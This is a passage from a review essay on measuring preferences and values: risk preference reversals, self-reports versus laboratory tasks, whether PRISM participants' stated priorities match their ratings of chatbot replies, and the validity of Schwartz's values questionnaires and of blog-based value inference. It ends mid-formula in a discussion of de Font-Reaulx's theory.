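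Many psychologists conclude from reversals that people have no stable preferences and instead construct preferences for each task. Some economists conclude that one of the methods is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual evidence establishes neither conclusion, because stable preferences can produce the same pattern if one method is noisier than the other.

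Suppose someone values a lottery at $12, so she prefers it to a certain $10. Her momentary sense of its value varies around $12, with a standard deviation of $6 when she chooses and $2 when she states a price. If both errors are normally distributed, she will choose the certain $10 about 37% of the time but price the lottery below $10 about 16% of the time. She therefore seems more risk-averse when she chooses, even though her underlying preference is stable. If the certain amount were $14, she would choose it 63% of the time and price the lottery below it 84% of the time, so she would seem less risk-averse when she chooses.

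Both percentages are always on the same side of 50%, because errors that are equally likely in either direction do not change which option she prefers on balance. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the same is true of a population if preferences are also symmetrically distributed and unrelated to the noise. Checking whether the percentages are on the same side of 50% is therefore a better test of stable preferences than checking whether they are equal.

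They applied the test to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. People chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones, as expected from the literature on preference reversals. But the results were significantly incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones.

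This does not show that preferences are stable, since half of all possible combinations of the two percentages would pass the test. The recent studies allow a stricter test because they link each person's choices to that person's own valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted these data into 84 groups, each with a different valuation task, and assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves. They rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were stable in about 80% of the groups. Choices implied more aversion to risk in about half of the groups, and valuations did in the other half. People tended to be more cautious in their choices when they compared a certain amount with a two-outcome lottery, and more cautious in their valuations when the lottery had three outcomes.

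The stricter test assumes that valuations follow a bell curve, but they were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean, which may explain some of the rejections. If the result holds, an analyst cannot use a fixed correction to convert prices into choices, because the correction would depend on the kind of lottery.

Choices and valuations still agree far better than lottery tasks and questionnaires do. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the correlation between the preferences behind choices and those behind valuations, and in the middle half of the groups this bound ranges from 0.31 to 0.42. Both methods used the same lotteries, which probably helps.

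### Are self-reports better, or only more alike?

Propensity measures agree with one another more than behavioral tasks do, and they are more repeatable. They may be better measures, or these results may reflect a shared method. People bring the same habits of using a scale and the same self-image to every questionnaire, and a self-image can be stable even if it is mistaken.

In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) investigated what people base their answers on. In two German surveys, 3,493 people rated from 0 to 10 how prepared they generally were to take risks. They were then asked what they had been thinking of when they answered, and what their biggest risks of the past year had been. Most said they had thought of their own experiences and behavior, and only a minority compared themselves with others.

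The risks people described were mainly voluntary acts with serious consequences, such as investing, moving house, changing careers or riding a motorcycle. Gambling, the model for most laboratory tasks, made up only about 2.5% of the areas of risk they mentioned. Among those who described a gambling risk from the past year, 26% said it had not been worth taking, compared with 9% for risks in general. This supports the idea that lottery tasks cover a small and unusual part of what people mean by risk.

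Respondents rarely mentioned smoking, drinking or other habits whose harm builds up slowly, but many frequency measures count these habits. This may also help to explain why propensity and frequency measures disagree. A heavy smoker who has never changed jobs or invested in shares may sincerely describe himself as cautious.

Nine readers then tried to guess each person's rating from the text alone. Their average guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.27, even though the typical text was only ten words long. Arslan and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge themselves by cues that others also recognize. But it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because each person wrote their own text after rating themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks of herself as daring would recall her few daring acts, and the readers would agree with her.

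Evidence from outside the person is more informative. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which reports from people who knew the person correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports and about 0.1 with behavioral tasks. Acquaintances may believe some of the person's illusions about herself, since they hear the same stories, but they do not have her habits of filling in a scale.

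Bokern and colleagues also compared their measures with official records of savings, investments, debts and self-employment, and with survey answers about COVID-19 precautions. Each of the four questions about risk was significantly related to at least six of the seven types of behavior, while none of the paid tasks was related to more than three, even after correction for noise. People whose willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, an increase of 37% over the average rate. Because the investment data came from official records, a shared questionnaire method cannot explain this correlation.

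The advantage is less clear in some studies. Bokern and colleagues review three earlier population studies, in Britain, Thailand and the Netherlands, with between 661 and 1,122 participants each. In each study, no method, stated or revealed, correlated significantly with more than three types of real-life behavior. These studies were smaller and relied on self-reported behavior instead of official records.

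Propensity and frequency measures are both self-reports, so a general tendency to present oneself as daring would raise the correlation between them. That correlation is only around 0.1 in the meta-analysis, which is also evidence against a large shared bias. A bias specific to rating scales could still inflate the agreement among propensity measures. The low correlation does not rule this out, because frequency questions usually ask for a number of cigarettes or drinks rather than a rating.

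The self-reports therefore seem to contain information that the tasks miss. But the findings of Arslan and colleagues suggest that people may answer a question about risk by recalling what they have done. Someone who owns shares, for example, may call herself willing to take financial risks because she remembers buying them. If so, her answer predicts the official record partly because it summarizes the same purchases. The success of self-reports would then show that a person's summary of many important choices is a better guide than a few small choices in a laboratory, not that words are a better guide than actions.

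When people judge their own preferences by recalling past choices, stated and revealed preferences are less independent than their names suggest, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of validity. If Marta says she is a careful driver because she remembers driving carefully, her statement and her driving record describe the same trips. A stronger test would compare her statement with later choices in unfamiliar conditions, such as whether she sets out on an icy morning in a city she has just moved to.

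## Stated priorities against ratings of AI responses

If people judge their preferences by recalling past choices, a fairer test would ask them to state their preferences first and then evaluate something new. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study with this design. Participants first reported what they wanted from AI responses in general, then wrote prompts and rated the replies of several chatbots. The ratings date from late 2023, so they concern models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

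Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used these data to check whether 1,396 participants who rated 29,347 responses rewarded what they had said mattered. They found either clear agreement or none, depending on how they measured the attribute a person had named.

### Seven priorities and up to four replies

Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Chen and colleagues analyzed seven attributes: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity, and whether responses reflect the participant's own values.

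Sliders of this kind make nearly everything look important. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and fluency 87. Only the wish for responses to reflect one's own values averaged near the middle, at 54. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 49% of participants asked for truthfulness in free text, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers.

Chen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with relative priorities. They subtracted each person's average from that person's seven scores and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. These analyses exclude the 33 people who scored all seven attributes the same, because they have no relative priorities.

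Each conversation began with a prompt that went to as many as four models, and the participant scored their replies from 1 to 100. The top-rated model continued the conversation, so the ratings had a consequence. Chen and colleagues compared only replies to the same prompt, which removes differences between generous and strict raters and between easy and hard requests. They also allowed for each model's average rating and each reply's position on the screen. Simplified to a single attribute, their model is

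rating = prompt average + (β + γ × priority) × attribute + other terms.

β is the weight that a person gives to the attribute when it is of average priority to her. γ is the increase in that weight when her priority is one standard deviation higher, so it measures agreement between statements and ratings. If γ is zero, people who put factuality first reward factual replies no more than people who put it last.

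### Three ways to measure an attribute

The model needs a number for how factual, safe or creative each reply is, and PRISM contains no such number. Chen and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- **Text features.** A program counts something in the reply that should go with the attribute.
- **Feature combinations.** A weighted sum of twelve text features, including length and formatting, predicts how people perceive the attribute. The weights come from participants' own ratings of how well their favorite reply performed on it.
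- **Model profiles.** Each reply gets the average performance rating that other participants gave its model on that attribute. Someone who cares about factuality may see it everywhere, so Chen and colleagues first removed the part of each rating that the rater's own priorities predicted.

They built the combinations and profiles on a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so nobody's perceptions helped predict that person's ratings. The table shows γ for each attribute when all three measures are in the same model.

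| Attribute | Text feature | γ, text feature | γ, combination | γ, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Fluency | Few defects, such as cut-off sentences | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Diversity | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Phrases such as "be careful" | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalized words | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
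| Creativity | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Own values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | | **0.00** | **0.33** | **0.85** |

The averages have standard errors of 0.09, 0.14 and 0.23. Profiles agree with stated priorities significantly better than text features do. The combinations fall in between and do not differ significantly from either after correction for multiple tests.

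Even where the agreement is clear, it is small in practical terms. Suppose Ana puts an attribute one standard deviation above the average of her priorities and Ben puts it one below the average of his. With a γ of 0.85, a reply that scores one standard deviation higher on the attribute gains 1.7 points more in Ana's rating than in Ben's. By comparison, the best and worst replies to the same prompt typically differed by 52 points.

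### How a measure can hide agreement

Most of the text features were poor measures of what people perceived. With the other features in the model, the count of numbers and capitalized words had an association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, where 1 would be perfect correspondence, and the count of caution phrases had an association of −0.01 with perceived safety. Only the features for fluency and diversity did better, at 0.09 and 0.08. The weak factuality result isn't surprising, since an invented answer full of names and dates would score highly on that feature.

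A weak measure shrinks γ. Suppose people who rate factuality one standard deviation higher as a priority give one extra point for each standard deviation of perceived factuality. If a text feature correlates at 0.1 with perceived factuality and has no other connection to the ratings, the same people will give only about 0.1 extra points for each standard deviation of the feature. With a standard error of 0.09, the study would usually fail to detect that effect. A γ near zero for text features therefore doesn't show whether people know their priorities and act on them.

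Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had already noticed that people's stated priorities correlate only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices. They suggested explanations unrelated to self-knowledge. A person may care about safety but never raise a topic where it matters, or may find none of the four replies safe.

Safety does not fit the idea that agreement grows as the measure gets closer to perception. The feature combinations predicted new perceptions weakly, with correlations from 0.01 to 0.12, and the combination for safety had the lowest correlation but the highest γ. Participants rated their chosen replies so highly on safety (85 on average) that there was little variation to predict, which may explain the weak correlation but not the strong agreement.

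The profiles also failed for the attribute closest to personal values, the survey item about responses that reflect "my values or cultural perspectives". A profile averages other people's judgments of whether a model reflected *their* values, and a model that suits most of them may not suit a given participant. The text feature is specific to the participant, because it compares the reply with her description of herself, but similar wording is a crude sign of shared values. So the low coefficients for this attribute do not show that people ignored their values when they rated responses.

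### Matched and mismatched attributes

If a stated priority agrees with other attributes as well as it does with the matching one, that agreement is weak evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske's discriminant criteria test for this problem. The risk is serious here because the seven profiles correlate at 0.92 on average across the 21 models. Models that seemed more factual also seemed more helpful, creative and so on.

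Chen and colleagues therefore paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, for instance the priority on factuality with the profile for safety. With seven attributes, there are six ways to do this by moving every priority the same number of places along the list. When profiles were the only measure in the model, the average γ was 0.93 for the correct pairs and −0.06 for the mismatched pairs.

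The −0.06 is less impressive than it looks. Each person's relative priorities sum to zero, so, as with rankings, a positive link with one forces a negative link with another. If Chen and colleagues had estimated each pair separately and all priorities varied equally, this constraint alone would have made the mismatched pairs average about −0.16 (−0.93 divided by 6). A better comparison is the best-performing rearrangement, which had an average γ of 0.28, less than a third of 0.93.

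They also removed each model's average across the seven profiles, which they call common perceived quality. The remaining differences show whether people found a model more factual or more creative than its average would suggest. Stated priorities still agreed with these differences, with an average γ of 0.29 (standard error 0.08).

The fall from 0.93 to 0.29 doesn't necessarily mean that two-thirds of the agreement was about general quality. Profiles that correlate at 0.92 differ from their common average by only about 0.26 of a standard deviation. If both coefficients are per standard deviation of the measure, agreement that was entirely specific to each attribute would fall from 0.93 to about 0.24 because the remaining differences are small, which is close to the observed 0.29.

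### What could undermine the agreement

Chen and colleagues wrote a dated analysis plan before they fitted any model to the ratings, but did not register it publicly. They found no agreement in the main planned test, which used text features alone (average γ = 0.09, 95% CI −0.08 to 0.25). The profiles were a planned secondary check. They added the feature combinations and the comparison of all three measures later, so the contrast between 0.00 and 0.85 is exploratory. The result is stable across people, since profiles outperformed text features in all 50 random divisions of the participants. But this resampling cannot show whether Chen and colleagues would have emphasized the comparison if it had come out differently.

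A more serious problem is that profiles differ from text features in two ways at once. They record perceptions instead of word counts, and they describe a model instead of a single reply. Every reply from GPT-4 has the same factuality profile, whether or not it contains an error. Averages over many raters are also less noisy than a measurement of one short text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could average the text features for each model or, as Chen and colleagues recommend, have independent readers judge each reply for factuality, safety and the rest.

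The profiles are also selective, because participants rated only their favorite reply on the seven attributes. A weak model's profile therefore describes only the few replies that participants preferred to the alternatives. There are only 21 models, and the standard errors account for the sampling of participants but not of models.

The age of the data matters most for fluency, which has one of the highest coefficients. About 13% of the replies broke off mid-sentence because of a length limit, and some models invented further turns of the conversation, so people who cared about good writing had obvious differences to reward. Current models write well much more consistently, so the same priority might now have little effect on ratings.

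### Length, which had no slider

Length was the strongest predictor of ratings among the twelve text features, even though the survey had no question about it. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for similarity to the prompt and almost nothing for caution phrases. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to answer in about 50 words to prevent length from influencing the ratings. Participants also preferred longer replies later in the conversations, when they compared two replies from the same model, but the preference was weaker.

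A preference for longer replies could be a bias or a sign of something people value. Participants perceived longer replies as more factual and covering more viewpoints. Within the 50-word limit, a longer reply may have contained more information or only looked more thorough. An experiment that varied length and information separately could distinguish these possibilities, but ratings of natural replies cannot.

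Participants' relative priorities on the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but their written comments about length did. After each conversation, participants described what they would change, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer replies. They detected a request for shorter replies from 7% of participants and one for longer replies from 24%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The true relationship is uncertain because the rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified, and about a quarter of those they flagged were mistakes.

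Requests about length had no detectable relation to the ratings in the same conversation, where one might expect the closest match, possibly because people commented on the whole conversation while the ratings covered only its opening replies.

If a user says she wants "helpful" answers, a developer still has to guess whether she finds long or short answers more helpful. Asking her directly about length avoids the guess. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues report that several participants used the survey's "Other" box to request "short", "concise" or "blunt" responses, so some evidently wanted to be asked about this.

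The reasons people gave for particular choices are harder to use. After each conversation, participants rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice. These ratings were closely associated with participants' ratings of how well the reply had performed on the same attribute (a standardized association of 0.55), but hardly at all with the matching text feature (0.03). However, participants gave both sets of ratings at the same time, in response to nearly identical wording, so much of the agreement may come from the shared method.

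### Real differences that are hard to estimate

People can differ in what they value even when nobody can tell what a particular person values. Chen and colleagues split the variation in the weight people give to response length into a part that is stable for each person and a part that changes between conversations. The average weight was 0.23, and the stable part had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people consistently prefer shorter replies.

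The evidence for stable differences is strong if the statistical model is right. The test statistic for length was 103, while the largest value in 100 simulated datasets without stable differences was 5.7. Differences in people's prompt lengths did not explain the result. A second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it, because its interval for the stable variance included zero.

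Estimates for individual participants were nearly useless, though. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weight on length in each. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.02. A correlation this low is compatible with stable differences. When simulated people had stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation was still only 0.04, because half a history is about three conversations with four short replies each.

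If three conversations give a reliability of 0.044, reaching 0.5 would take about 65 conversations and reaching 0.8 about 260, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test. The median participant had six. An assistant that someone uses every day could collect 260 within a year, provided the person rated several replies each time and didn't change in the meantime.

Short histories also limit what personal information can add to predictions. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs of replies as the participant had. This is a reasonable baseline, since *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% for a much larger model trained on PRISM and tested on other pairs from unseen participants. The changes below are in percentage points.

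| Information added | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about length, format or refusals in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Stated priorities, with profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Stated priorities, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
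| A better model for everyone, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is one more correct pair in about 770, and it might be partly luck because the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Stated priorities added nothing detectable, even when combined with the profiles that had shown clear agreement. Agreement across more than a thousand people can be statistically convincing but too weak to predict which reply one of them will prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues likewise found that training a model on each person's own ratings raised later ratings by only 1.5 points out of 100 compared with training on everyone's ratings.

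### Readers' tastes in fiction

Longer histories of a person's choices should improve predictions. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then had each reader choose the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 76% accuracy. The best model that used stated tastes reached about 62% on new choices by the same readers. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences are of limited use for predicting choices.

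The gap is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. Chung and colleagues tested each version of the 76% model on at most ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. By this rule, a model that guessed at random, independently in each round, would score about 74%. A real model's answers are similar from round to round, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. The same kind of model scored 54% when it also used stated tastes. Chung and colleagues chose that result by a similar rule, but they tested the model on more than 500 pairs at a time, which leaves much less room for luck.

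Methods without this selection give closer results. A simpler statistical model trained on a reader's own choices reached about 62%, and a language model given only the reader's survey answers and demographics reached 61%. However, a language model may do nearly as well by predicting what most readers like, so the 61% does not show that the survey answers were informative.

The questions also did not match the task. Readers rated the importance of a gripping plot and rich characters, but they chose between 150-word excerpts, which have little room for either. A reader who loves intricate plots could choose between these excerpts by their prose alone without contradicting her ratings. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have missed what guided the choices.

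## Whether measures of personal values tell values apart

Chen and colleagues had no theory of how closely a wish for factual replies should go with a wish for safe ones. Research on personal values does have such a theory. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz argues that ten basic values cover what people in all cultures treat as guiding principles, and that some of them are compatible while others conflict. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a text he drafted in the early 2000s, defines each value by its goal:

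| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
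| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by social standards |

The list is ordered so that each value is compatible with those next to it. It forms a circle, because achievement, at the bottom, is also next to power, at the top. Schwartz explains the order by the consequences of acting on a value. Someone who pursues success tends to gain authority over others, but often gets in the way of people who need her help. Achievement is therefore next to power and opposite benevolence. Two broader conflicts summarize the circle. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly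 to self-enhancement.

The circle provides a stricter test than the rule that different values should not correlate. Ten columns of random numbers can satisfy that rule because they hardly correlate, and a good measure can break it because people who love excitement often love pleasure too. In the circle, neighbors should correlate positively, the correlation should fall with distance, and opposites should correlate negatively, which gives a prediction for each of the 45 pairs of values. There are 181,440 ways to arrange ten values in a circle, so a measure is unlikely to produce the right order by chance.

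### Two questionnaires compared

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rate 56 specific values, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. In his second, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of people, such as someone who wants "a lot of money and expensive things", and rate how much they resemble each person. The descriptions are a sentence or two long and don't mention values.

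In a study of 200 Israeli students who completed both, the two measures of the same value correlated at 0.44 to 0.70. Schwartz adjusted the correlations for each student's average rating, because some people call nearly everything important. Averaging his published correlations by distance around the circle gives this pattern:

| Steps apart on the circle | Average correlation between questionnaires |
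|---|---|
| 0 (same value) | 0.57 |
| 1 (neighbors) | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.26 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.31 |

The adjustment forces some correlations to be negative, as ranking does. But it only pushes the average correlation between different values slightly below zero, to about −0.06 here. It doesn't explain why the negative correlations are between values on opposite sides of the circle.

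Each value also correlated more strongly with the same value on the other questionnaire than with any different value there. The margin was narrowest for hedonism, whose two measures correlated at 0.50, while rated hedonism correlated at 0.49 with the portrait measure of stimulation. A replication with 321 German students gave nearly the same results.

The two questionnaires are fairly similar methods, though. Both are self-reports, so any errors in a person's self-image can affect both, and some of the portraits paraphrase items from the older questionnaire. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that a general tendency to give socially desirable answers is unrelated to how important people say their values are, but people could still be sincerely mistaken about their values.

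### Neighbors that merge

The items within each portrait scale agree rather poorly because Schwartz chose them to cover different parts of a value instead of repeating one idea. Internal consistency evidently understates how repeatable the scores are. For self-direction, the internal consistencies of the two questionnaires (0.53 and 0.45) imply that their scores should correlate at no more than 0.49, yet the observed correlation was 0.63. When students answered the portraits again two weeks later, the correlations with their first scores were 0.66 to 0.88.

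This breadth makes it harder to separate neighboring values. The European Social Survey uses a short version with only 21 portraits. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* (Knoppen and Saris, 2009) reports that in three studies of the survey's data, researchers could distinguish only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security. They had to merge the other six values into neighboring pairs: power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and benevolence with universalism.

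Knoppen and Saris then fitted a model with ten separate values to 395 German students' answers to all 40 portraits. The model did not fit, and their software flagged 78 possible errors in it. They attribute the problem to the items, not the values. One of the three portraits for power describes a person who wants to be rich, which may reflect achievement as much as power. The portraits for achievement seem to mix reaching one's goals with winning recognition. Knoppen and Saris propose 15 narrower values with more uniform items.

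Schwartz expects some blurring between neighboring values, because he regards values as a circular continuum with arbitrary boundaries. He and his colleagues have since divided the circle into 19 values, and *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* supports this finer division. An AI system can therefore use a short questionnaire to tell whether a person leans toward security or stimulation, but often not whether she wants power or achievement.

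### Rating, ranking and best–worst choice

Best–worst choice shows people a few values at a time and asks which matters most and which least, so they can't call every value important. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere randomly assigned members of an online panel in Western Australia to either a rating or a best–worst format. The 202 people in the rating group completed Schwartz's first questionnaire, while the 404 in the best–worst group made choices from eleven small sets. A value's score was the number of times a person chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important, divided by how often it appeared.

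On average, both groups put benevolence first and power last. The ratings did not separate the values in between well, and four of the ten values had the same mean, 4.36 on a scale from −1 to 7. Lee and colleagues then mapped the correlations among the values for each method and compared the order of the values around each map with their order in Schwartz's circle. The rank correlation was 0.99 for best–worst choices and 0.73 for ratings. The ratings map placed achievement and security on the wrong side, near benevolence.

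Some of this advantage may come from the design. The best–worst group was twice as large, so its correlations were less noisy. The map of the ratings also used raw scores, as Schwartz recommends for such maps, so it still contained the differences between respondents in average rating that he removes from other analyses. Nobody completed both tasks, so the study cannot show whether a person who scores high on security in one format would do so in the other. Because support for the 19 values had depended on a single questionnaire, Lee, Sneddon and colleagues later developed a forced-choice measure of them in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*.

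*The Measurement of Values and Individualism-Collectivism* (Oishi et al., 1998) compared three measures: Schwartz's ratings, choices between pairs of values, and a measure based on personal strivings (the goals people pursue in daily life). The three converged and correlated similarly with measures of individualism and collectivism. Including strivings makes this comparison more informative than one between two rating scales, although people still report their strivings in words.

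A measure that separates values more clearly doesn't necessarily predict better. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same people rank and rate 42 values to test the common assumption that rankings are more valid because they force people to differentiate. The ratings had better predictive validity, possibly because some people hold two values equally and have to invent a difference when they rank them.

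### Scenarios and comparisons between cultures

A scenario item describes a situation and asks what the respondent would do. *Scenario-based scales measuring cultural orientations of business owners* (König, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a poorly qualified nephew who asks a business owner for a job. The owner says whether she would hire him, instead of rating how much she cares for her family. Her answer is closer to a choice than a rating is, although the choice is hypothetical.

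The best-known evidence for scenarios comes from a 1997 study by Peng, Nisbett and Wong, who tested value measures against the judgments of experts on Chinese and American culture. Heine, Lehman and colleagues report in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* that differences between Chinese and American answers on value scales explained virtually none of the variance in the experts' predictions. For example, Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals", and Americans were more likely to value humility. Answers to scenarios about the same values did match the experts' predictions. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) note in *Rating versus ranking* that Peng and his coauthors also found long rankings unstable and inconsistent.

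The criterion is weak because the experts may share stereotypes about the two cultures. If so, the scenarios agreed with the stereotype and the ratings did not. But there is also good reason to distrust the ratings, because people compare themselves with those around them. Heine and colleagues illustrate this with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels tall where the average is 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 feels short where the average is 6 feet, so their answers to "Are you tall?" would reverse the true order. Similarly, a Japanese respondent may judge her independence by a lower standard than a Canadian does. When Heine and colleagues changed the comparison group, the expected cultural differences grew.

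Such a shift in standards would not show up in the Israeli students' correlation matrix, because moving everyone's scores by the same amount leaves the correlations unchanged. A questionnaire can therefore reproduce the circle of values in every country and still rank the countries wrongly.

### How well values predict behavior

A questionnaire could also reproduce the circle if it recorded only how people like to talk about values. Schwartz therefore lists behaviors that are related to value scores as the theory predicts, including voting, consumer purchases and religious observance. These relationships vary considerably in strength. Among the Israeli students, those in economics or business averaged 3.54 on power, on a six-point scale, and those in the humanities averaged 2.66. In a sample of 3,210 South Africans, by contrast, drinking alcohol correlated most strongly with tradition (−0.18),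 and its strongest positive correlation was with hedonism (0.12). Even tradition accounts for only about 3% of the differences in drinking.

Correlations tend to be higher when the outcome is another questionnaire. Among 395 German students, conformity correlated at 0.54 with a scale that measured belief in discipline and obedience. But the two measures overlap in content, since saying that obedience matters to you is largely the same as agreeing that obedience is essential.

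Lee and colleagues asked their participants how often they did 20 everyday things, two for each value. With unadjusted ratings, 111 of the 200 correlations between values and behaviors were statistically significant, and 55 of those linked a value to a behavior that belonged neither to it nor to a neighboring value. People who rated everything as important apparently also reported doing everything often. Adjusting for each person's average ratings reduced the 55 to seven, and best–worst choices produced eight.

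These look like good results for discriminant validity. There are about 140 such correlations, so chance alone would make around seven significant at the 5% level. However, the circle also predicts negative correlations. For instance, people who value stimulation should do fewer of the things that express security. If the counts include negative correlations, the study found hardly any sign of them, perhaps because they were too weak to detect in samples of this size. The behaviors were also self-reported.

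### Values inferred from blogs

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, tried to measure people's values from 791 blogs instead of asking them directly. They used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to turn each blog into short statements of opinion, such as that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, which they had trained, classified each statement as relevant or irrelevant to a given value. Each relevant statement's score was the probability that it supported the value minus the probability that it opposed it. A blogger's score on a value was the average over all their relevant statements.

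The second model judged single statements well. On 200 questionnaire items about values that it had not seen in training, it judged relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction correctly 91.5% of the time. Showing that the averages describe the authors is harder, and Ye and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence.

The first is stability. In 86.6% of 48,888 cases, the score for a single statement was consistent with the blogger's overall score. But each overall score is an average that includes the statement being compared with it. Consistency would also be high for any value that nearly all bloggers support, even if they did not differ at all.

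Ye and colleagues also mapped the correlations among the values and recovered most of the circle. Values from the same broad group generally appeared together, although conservation was farther from the other groups than the theory predicts. This is weak evidence about the writers' values, because the model alone could have produced the circle. If it scores sentences like "I quit my job to cycle across Chile" high on stimulation and self-direction and low on security, writers with many such sentences will score high on the first two values and low on the third. The same correlations would appear if the sentences were assigned to writers at random, because value scores averaged over random sets of sentences correlate in the same way as the scores of individual sentences.

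Language models can supply the structure of values on their own. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, asked ChatGPT to elaborate on items from one of Schwartz's questionnaires and counted the value-related words in the output. The text largely matched the value in each prompt, with some overlap among the socially oriented values, even though it didn't reflect any person's values. A model trained on writing about values, including value theory, may likewise connect stimulation with self-direction when it infers values from a blog, regardless of who wrote it.

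The third kind of evidence is a comparison with an older measure, a dictionary of 1,068 words. In this dictionary, words such as "danger" and "threat" count toward security. For the four broad groups, the two measures of the same value correlated as follows:

| Broad value | Correlation between model and dictionary |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.04 |
| Conservation | 0.07 |
| Openness to change | 0.04 |
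| Self-enhancement | 0.09 |

Ye and colleagues concede that the correlations are not strong but consider them supportive because most have the expected sign. The correlations nearly fail Campbell and Fiske's first criterion. With 791 authors, a correlation has to reach about 0.07 to differ significantly from zero, and only the one for self-enhancement clearly does. The model's openness scores even correlated slightly more with the dictionary's self-enhancement scores (0.05) than with its openness scores. Using the same text for both measures should, if anything, inflate the correlations. For example, a blogger writing during exams will probably score higher on achievement by both.

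Ye and colleagues argue that the dictionary is at fault when the measures disagree. In one post, it missed the writer's joy at a teacher's praise and counted the word "money" toward power, although the writer had only picked some up. They may well be right, but if the dictionary is that poor, agreement with it would not have validated the new measure either.

The last test is described as predictive, but it compares men's and women's scores and involves no later behavior. In earlier research, men gave more weight to power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, and women to benevolence and universalism. The blog scores differed in the same directions. A measure that only detected which topics men and women write about could also pass this test. The seven differences are not independent tests, because neighboring values tend to be positively correlated. Gender differences in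 values are also small, according to Schwartz, so they reveal little about any one author.

A convincing study would have authors complete a value survey as well, then check whether each author's text matches that author's answers better than it matches other people's. It should also repeat the analysis with shuffled sentences. If the circular arrangement of values still appears after shuffling, it is not evidence about the authors. Newer language models would misread fewer sentences than GPT-3.5 did, but their results would need the same check.

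### Inferring one value from another

The circle applies to broad values and predicts the same relationships for everyone. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx presents a theory that makes predictions about specific values and individual people. He starts from the problem that people never get to demonstrate most of what they care about. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to show it. An AI system could still infer this from his concern for his health, because people value many things as means to other things they value.

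His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …,

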